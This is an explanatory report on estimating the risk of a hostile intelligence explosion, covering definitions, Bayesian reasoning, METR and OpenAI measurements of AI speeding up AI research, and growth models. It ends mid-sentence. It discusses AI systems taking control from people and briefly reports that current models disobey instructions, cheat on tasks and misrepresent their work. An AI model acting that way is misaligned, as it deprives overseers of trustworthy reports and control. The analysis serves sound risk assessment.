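# Estimating the risk of a hostile intelligence explosion from current AI progress

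## What a hostile intelligence explosion is and what a probability of it would mean

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI. It is hostile if the resulting systems take control from people against their interests. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades people could do little more than argue about it, because machines contributed almost nothing to AI research. AI companies now use their own systems to write code and run experiments, and several organisations publish figures on how quickly this practice is spreading. Some readers conclude from these figures that an explosion is close, and some also estimate the probability of a hostile one. Whether the figures can support such an estimate depends on how the event is defined and what kind of probability is meant.

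### From Good's argument to a definition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

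Good's premises don't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first such machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor manages a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the series levels off about 21% above the first machine. An explosion requires improvements that stay large enough and come quickly enough. Whether they do depends on how research works, which no definition of intelligence can settle. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) therefore leaves several outcomes open in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: capabilities may explode, AI may only multiply the speed of progress, or the gains may fizzle out.

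A more recent paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that achieves in months or less advances that would otherwise take years. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of its rival OpenAI. The paper describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

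Better hardware could contribute to the same loop, but it takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on the software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better software alone while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

A software intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, is a narrower event than self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues count this as necessary for an explosion, but it isn't sufficient, because progress could feed on itself and still take decades to become dramatic. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore at least as probable as an explosion,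 and anyone who gives a probability has to say which of the two it refers to.

### Singularity, fast progress and misuse

Many writers use the looser term "the singularity" for all of this. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes our old models of the world useless. He allowed that such intelligence might come from computer networks, links between people and computers, or biology. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, meant a period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. Definitions and models had become numerous enough for Anders Sandberg (2009) to review them in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

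In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a curve goes to infinity. Fast growth alone does not produce one. A measure of AI capability that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold every two years but never becomes infinite. Suppose instead that each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so that the first takes 6 months, the next 4.5 and the next about 3.4. By month 22 the measure has grown more than 256-fold, compared with about thirteenfold under steady doubling. It goes to infinity at month 24, because infinitely many of these shrinking doubling times add up to only 24 months.

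Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to follow such a curve to its end, because some limit would stop it first. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. So an intelligence explosion requires doubling times to shorten for a while, but doesn't require a singularity.

Both curves in the example double once in the first six months, so an observer with only that much data could not tell them apart. People who follow AI research today disagree over similarly ambiguous evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, and others who see AI tools in a human-run workflow as no more remarkable than digital spreadsheets replacing paper ones.

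Accounts of an intelligence explosion also differ over what grows. Many recent models track the efficiency of AI software, so the quantity that explodes is the AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Ord calls this a labour explosion and notes that there is still no model of rising intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes a much stronger claim, that the general intelligence of machines will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond the average human's. David Chalmers, whom Thorstad criticises, considers a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. A reader could accept all of Thorstad's objections and still think it likely that AI will compress a few years of AI research into a few months. Sceptics who give low probabilities and believers who give high ones are therefore sometimes estimating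 different events.

Chan and colleagues treat human misuse of AI as a separate danger. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, or people with privileged access to the best systems might use them to threaten public institutions. In these cases, people keep control of the AI and use it against other people. An intelligence explosion could make such disasters more likely, but the probability of a hostile intelligence explosion does not include them. It also does not include any loss of control to AI systems through ordinary, steady progress, so it is not an estimate of the danger of AI as a whole.

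### What "hostile" requires

An intelligence explosion is hostile when its AI systems have aims that conflict with people's interests and have the power to act on those aims even when people resist. An aim here is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system has feelings or is conscious.

Conflict and power can each occur without the other. Chan and colleagues report that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. This is conflict on a small scale, without the power to take control of society. An intelligence explosion whose systems did what people wanted would involve that power without the conflict, and it might lead to medical cures years or decades sooner.

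An intelligence explosion can be hostile without malice, just as a company that drains a marsh to plant maize harms the frogs without having anything against them. Vinge made a similar comparison when he wrote that people could no more treat a machine of the kind Good described as their tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can treat people as theirs. A hostile explosion also doesn't have to cause extinction. The outcomes that Chan and colleagues consider include the marginalisation of humanity, and people who survive with no say over their future have lost control too.

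Good had already distinguished the explosion from its outcome. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good says the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge complained that Good never explored what would happen if the machine were not docile.

### Three factors

The risk splits into three factors, which multiply:

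P(hostile explosion) = P(automation) × P(explosion, given automation) × P(hostility, given automation and explosion)

Automation means that AI systems do enough AI research that they could drive progress without more human researchers. The formula is an identity for any event that must pass through all three stages, but people can still make several kinds of mistakes when they multiply their own estimates of the factors.

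Each factor needs its own evidence. If AI systems complete longer and longer research tasks, that is evidence about automation, but very little evidence about whether ideas for improving AI will get harder to find. The explosion factor depends on how hard those ideas are to find, because the returns to research must be high enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. It also depends on whether computing power, data, tasks that resist automation or months-long training runs hold progress back.

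Whether an intelligence explosion would be hostile depends on which aims training gives AI systems and whether people can find and correct the wrong ones. The condition "given automation and explosion" matters to this estimate. Chan and colleagues argue that automation weakens oversight because people who no longer do the research lose the opportunity and expertise to spot faults. Good behaviour from closely supervised systems is therefore only partial evidence of how systems would behave when building their successors with little supervision.

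In issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. This estimate covers only the first factor, automation. Using it as the probability of an explosion assumes that the second factor equals 1, and using it as the probability of catastrophe assumes that the third does too.

### What kind of number it could be

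A probability can be an observed frequency. If 3 in every 1,000 houses burned down last year, an insurer can reasonably start from 0.3% for a similar house next year. A probability can also be the output of a tested model. A weather service runs a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and finds rain in 30% of the runs. It can then check thousands of past forecasts to see whether it rained on about 30% of the days that were given a 30% chance. Or a probability can be a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1.

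Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so anyone who wants a frequency for one has to borrow it from other events that seem similar. Growth models can also produce a probability, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have validated the relevant models only against growth of a few percent a year, well below the rates that an explosion could produce. If such a model yields an explosion in 40% of its runs, say, the figure reflects the modeller's credence, or degree of belief, about the inputs, expressed as the ranges chosen for them. It is not backed by a record of past forecasts. Any probability of a hostile intelligence explosion that someone offers today is likewise a credence, however much computation went into it.

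Credences are still subject to rules, and the one that governs how they respond to evidence is Bayes' rule. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose it rains on one night in five, so the odds that it rained last night are 1 to 4. This morning the street is wet. The street is wet on nine mornings in ten after a rainy night, and on one in ten after a dry night, because a cleaning lorry sometimes passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Multiplying the original odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, which is a probability of about 69%.

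If the lorry soaked the street every morning, the street would be wet whether or not it had rained. The ratio would be 1, so seeing a wet street should not change anyone's mind about whether it had rained. Likewise, when a new result is just what both of the camps CSET describes expected, it should not change either camp's mind.

The prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, and asks for correspondingly strong evidence. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 9 still leaves the probability below 1%. Much of the disagreement about intelligence explosions is over the prior, which the measurements do not determine. No finite likelihood ratio can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. According to Gizmodo, Good kept a small positive probability for the existence of God so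 that he could still learn from evidence.

### What would make an estimate rigorous

Since the number is a credence, rigour cannot mean that somebody has measured it. It can mean that the estimate meets four conditions:

- It names an event and a date, precisely enough that observers who disagree now would agree afterwards on whether the event had happened.
- It states the link from the data to the event, including the assumptions that carry a measurement of today's systems to a claim about future ones.
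- It reports its error, both in the measurements and in the choice of model.
- It can fail. Some observation, preferably an early one, would count against it.

Older forecasts show how demanding this is. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He named an event and a date, but the century ended without such a machine. This is only weak evidence against his judgment, because a forecaster who gives events a 55% chance should expect to be wrong 45% of the time. Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast has a date and a link to data, but no probability. Clark gives a probability and a date, but his event is a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build its own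 successor, and people could disagree well into 2029 about whether any system meets that description.

Even the first condition is a problem for the explosion itself. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a precise, usable definition of the event is tricky and leave it to future work. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress would speed up with no growth in outside inputs, but nobody can observe that directly while companies keep adding computing power.

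The fourth condition is also hard to meet because low probabilities are hard to test. If one person gives a hostile explosion a 5% chance by 2035 and another gives it 0.1%, both expect that none will happen, and if none does, neither estimate is refuted. Such estimates can be tested mainly by checking nearer-term forecasts that the same reasoning implies, such as how much AI research machines will do by a given year and how much faster progress will be by then.

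The third condition covers only known unknowns, which are questions that people have identified but not yet answered, such as how much computing power AI experiments will need as models grow. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the person reasoning has not thought of, and so has given no probability.

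## What has been measured about AI speeding up AI research

Of the three factors in the risk, automation has the most data. Researchers test successive models on similar tasks to see whether scores are rising faster than before. They also examine how much work staff at AI companies give to AI systems and how often the systems succeed. By November 2026, test scores at Anthropic suggested that its progress had roughly doubled in speed, but records of everyday work at OpenAI and Google suggested that AI systems had much more modest abilities when working unaided.

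### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on each one and records whether it succeeds. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

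P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish or fail a task in minutes, rather than working for five hours.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. On the fitted curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because the curve is so shallow, the horizon is sensitive to small errors. Overestimating the odds of success on long tasks by a factor of 1.5 would double the estimated horizon. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20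 hours, and METR attributed this high limit to noise from limited data.

The problem gets worse as models improve, because METR has few very long tasks. Once a model completes most of them, the curve falls to 50% beyond the tasks that people have timed, and the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours".

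METR's earlier data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of growth rose. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecasts that it will slow again once one kind of training takes up a sizable part of computing budgets. Detecting a further acceleration in 2026 requires a stable earlier trend, which METR's task suite can no longer provide at the top of its range.

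### Capability indices

A capability index combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one score per model. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic computes its own version, AECI. An index has to compare models that developers never ran on the same tests. It does this by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assuming that

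score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark has a capability equal to that benchmark's difficulty. An old benchmark and a newer, harder one can be placed on the same scale if some models have scores on both.

The zero point and unit of Epoch's scale are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, but this doesn't make the newer model 11% more capable. People compare points per year, which assumes that a point means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year throughout. If a different assumption about task difficulty stretches the upper part of the scale by half, the same test results would show a gain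 of 10 points a year at first and 15 later.

A model's index score also depends on which tests the index includes, and it measures the model relative to other language models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Anthropic's models do better on software than their overall score would suggest. A company's scores could therefore rise faster on one mix of tests than on another without any change in how it does research.

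In principle, an index and a time horizon can be checked against each other. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. When Mythos Preview appeared to be ahead of trend, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* predicted an 80% horizon of around six hours and called this a key thing to watch. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows four hours. This is slight evidence against the acceleration, but it comes from a single model close to the limit of what METR can measure.

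### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study based on what it called unprecedented access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used for training), headcount, code volume and internal surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which the team used mostly for data analysis.

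The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for these models and did not try them itself.

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all the evidence they saw, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

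People also cite several other figures, some of them from the system cards that Anthropic publishes about its testing of each new model.

| Estimated acceleration at Anthropic | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| About 1.7 times | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main AECI analysis, with newer unreleased models |
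| 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR's AECI analysis under other assumptions |
| 1.4 times | METR's AECI analysis with models from all developers |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Rates that would not surprise METR's staff, given all the evidence |

Press accounts disagree because they report different ranges, the two widest of which come from different kinds of evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports 1.1 to 2.9, the range of the benchmark result under different methods. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports 1.3 to 3, a judgment by people who had also seen non-public evidence.

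In the sequence 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, the last step doesn't show that the acceleration was itself speeding up. Infobae reports that METR's figure exceeds the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included data from newer, unreleased models. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the Opus 5.5 figure, points out that with public models alone one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change. Anthropic's earlier numbers were consistent with that interpretation. Its frontier had risen about 13.6 AECI points a year through Opus 4.6, based on a line fitted to only eight models. Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the line, while the later but less capable Opus 4.7 was within about one point of it.

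A one-off improvement in training would produce a jump, whereas AI systems that keep making researchers faster should produce a lasting increase in the slope. The evidence from the unreleased models favours a change of slope, but these are the models outsiders know least about.

### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models for the fit. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which stretches or compresses the scale, gives results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark fit alone is not enough to show a doubling.

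Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can barely distinguish between strong models.

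The acceleration is the ratio of recent growth to earlier growth, so a slow earlier period also raises it. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Todd had raised the possibility of a low baseline in the spring, when he noted that Anthropic had been behind on ECI and might have caught up.

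METR also describes errors in the other direction. Some growth rates may have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. But the index consists of tasks whose answers people can check, and choosing a research direction has no such answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this difference in Claude, which can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue.

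### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, didn't cause the acceleration. Todd had also considered that explanation for Mythos. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, and Bot Mutiny reports this guess as "perhaps about 80 percent". If progress is now twice as fast, AI adds about 0.8 times the earlier pace and everything else adds about 0.2. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

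Attributing the acceleration to AI is much less secure than ruling out training compute. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though it leaves AI's share open. This is compatible with METR's conclusion, which excluded only training compute. The explanations also overlap, because money spent on running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) counts as both spending and AI assistance.

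Progress has also accelerated before because of a new training method. Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures of capability and found that three sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump in capability and growth two to three times as fast as that of other models. Capability growth can therefore speed up without AI doing the research, and the trend alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

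METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Supporting that conclusion requires a growth model as well as a lack of evidence for bottlenecks.

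Anthropic's researchers told the team that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though they described "signs of life" for fully autonomous contributions.

### Redactions and earlier disclosures

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. That evidence includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it has several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter.

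Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis from Anthropic "in the coming weeks".

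The study had other limits. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

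There is some reason to prefer METR's figure to Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but one below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close to 2 the company thought the speed-up was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

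In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, and relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's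 evidence alone. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it, which METR studied in August.

### OpenAI's record of everyday work

Much of OpenAI's study *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, concerns real tasks that researchers gave to coding agents. The agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

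The agents' success rate varied widely with the kind of work. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of assignments to launch runs and 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The overall success rate can therefore rise without the agents getting better, if researchers give them more monitoring and less infrastructure work. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain some of the improvement.

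OpenAI's capability index shows a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of ECI. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates since late 2024. METR's main figure for Anthropic is a 90% increase.

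The comparison is rough because OpenAI measured its own models against an industry-wide trend that already includes much of the period when the acceleration would have happened, which brings the two rates closer together. Still, the gap between the companies fits the idea that Anthropic was partly catching up, since a company already near the frontier had less ground to recover. It would also fit a real difference in how well the two companies use AI for research. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

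OpenAI's researchers are using much more AI. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, up 62% in a month, and ran them for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. These figures measure inputs to research, and in a September post OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much as such figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

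### Benchmarks and the tasks that companies delegate

Naam uses this kind of data to challenge the benchmark trends. He derives an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's internal tasks and about nine minutes from a similar Google chart. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Converting current ECI scores into METR-style horizons gives horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

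The sixteen-minute figure for 80% success is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because here too success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Between OpenAI's two groups of tasks, the odds of success fall by a little over a third each time task length doubles. If the odds change at the same rate for shorter tasks, the success rate would reach 80% on tasks of roughly a quarter of an hour.

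Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project might need as little as a tenth of that time. A full tenfold correction would still leave the benchmark figures three to four times as long as OpenAI's. The benchmark figures are also extrapolations. METR's chart shows four hours at 80% success for Mythos Preview, which is about fifteen times OpenAI's figure before any correction for expertise.

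A constant gap would delay a given capability without changing the trend. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about eighteen months. Naam's case for a slower trend therefore depends on his other claim, that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. This is a more serious objection to extrapolating from benchmarks, but it covers only four months, and the set of tasks was not fixed. Researchers who trust an agent more will give it harder work, which can hold down its success rate even as it improves.

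Benchmarks use fixed tasks that lack the ambiguity of real assignments, while company records cover real assignments that change from month to month. The company records are more relevant to how much research AI can do without people, and they support Naam's view of the present level of autonomy. They are weaker evidence against an acceleration in which people remain in charge, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI assisting people.

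### Self-reported productivity

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence.

Even an accurate answer would not mean that the company advances 12 times as fast. For example, a project might take five days of a researcher's work and five days of waiting for a training run. If AI makes only the work 12 times as fast, the project takes about five and a half days instead of ten, which is less than twice as fast.

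More careful surveys give lower numbers. In a survey published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast (METR, 2026). METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR ran randomised trials, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI on a task. It found that models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. Its follow-up suggested a speed-up with newer models, but METR (2026) now considers the method unreliable because some developers declined to take part or held back certain tasks. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so randomised trials,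 the best way to measure its benefit, will stop working.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to derive a lower limit on the gain from the same figure. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and found in every case that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

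In a simple version of this reasoning, research output is the geometric mean of coding and all other work, with equal weights. If coding increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If half the new code is padding, coding has effectively increased only fourfold, and the factor falls to 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, which depends most on his assumption about code quality.

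### Who leads the work

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure automation directly. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude would be leading internal research by mid-2027.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. Models that overrate AI contributions would make the measured share too high, and a change in the models doing the rating could produce some of the trend. The share can also rise without AI taking over anything that people did before. If agents add many experiments that take few resources and that nobody would otherwise have run, the total amount of work grows and AI leads a larger share of it, while people still make the decisions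 on which progress depends.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the key ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on the first and largest stage of training said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those working on later training and on safety monitoring still named only people. These are a small number of employees' recollections of their own work, but they concern the origin of ideas, the part of research that benchmarks cover worst. The change they describe between September and November was small and limited to the first stage of training.

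## From measured growth rates to the chance of a self-sustaining explosion

The measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI describe how fast AI improves while people still run the research and companies keep adding chips. Researchers use growth models to estimate whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In these models, better AI systems do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find.

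### The condition for an explosion

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. In the form that Ord and others apply to AI, it reads:

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a chip in an hour. R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is above 0 and sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

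Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as the software improves. If β is 1, for example, the growth rate halves each time the software becomes twice as good. A company can offset this by hiring more researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R = C × A. The equation becomes:

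growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Only A changes here. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. As the software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, define the same number by what research yields. If doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2^r, the returns are r. Suppose that today's software took 1,000 researcher-years to develop and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Another 1,000 researcher-years would double the total and make the software 2^r times as efficient. Doubling the total again would take 2,000 researcher-years, which is twice as much work, but the AI researchers would now do it 2^r times as fast. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^r/2, or 2^(r−1).

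At r = 1.07 that factor is 1.05, so growth becomes 5% faster with every doubling of cumulative research. At r = 0.8 it is 0.87, so growth becomes 13% slower. At r = 1 growth is exponential. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes an earlier model by Tom Davidson that used the names "software singularity" for r above 1 and "software fizzle" for r below 1.

If r is only just above 1, the explosion is very slow, so an r above 1 doesn't imply that years of progress will happen in months. Suppose AI does all the research and efficiency is initially growing at a rate that would double it in six months. With r = 1.07 and no duplication, efficiency would have to rise about 40,000-fold before progress was twice as fast as at the start, which would take about five and a half years. With r = 2, it would only have to rise fourfold, which would take about nine months.

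### Capability and efficiency

Setting R equal to C × A assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

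Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, replaces the single measure with two. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. He counts doing a task better as a gain in efficiency, because he assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task.

In his model, an explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks ever faster, but research has to wait for the tasks that only people can do, which economists call a Baumol effect. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them and there are no additional AI researchers.

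The limit that people impose has an exact form. If L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, then even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research output above

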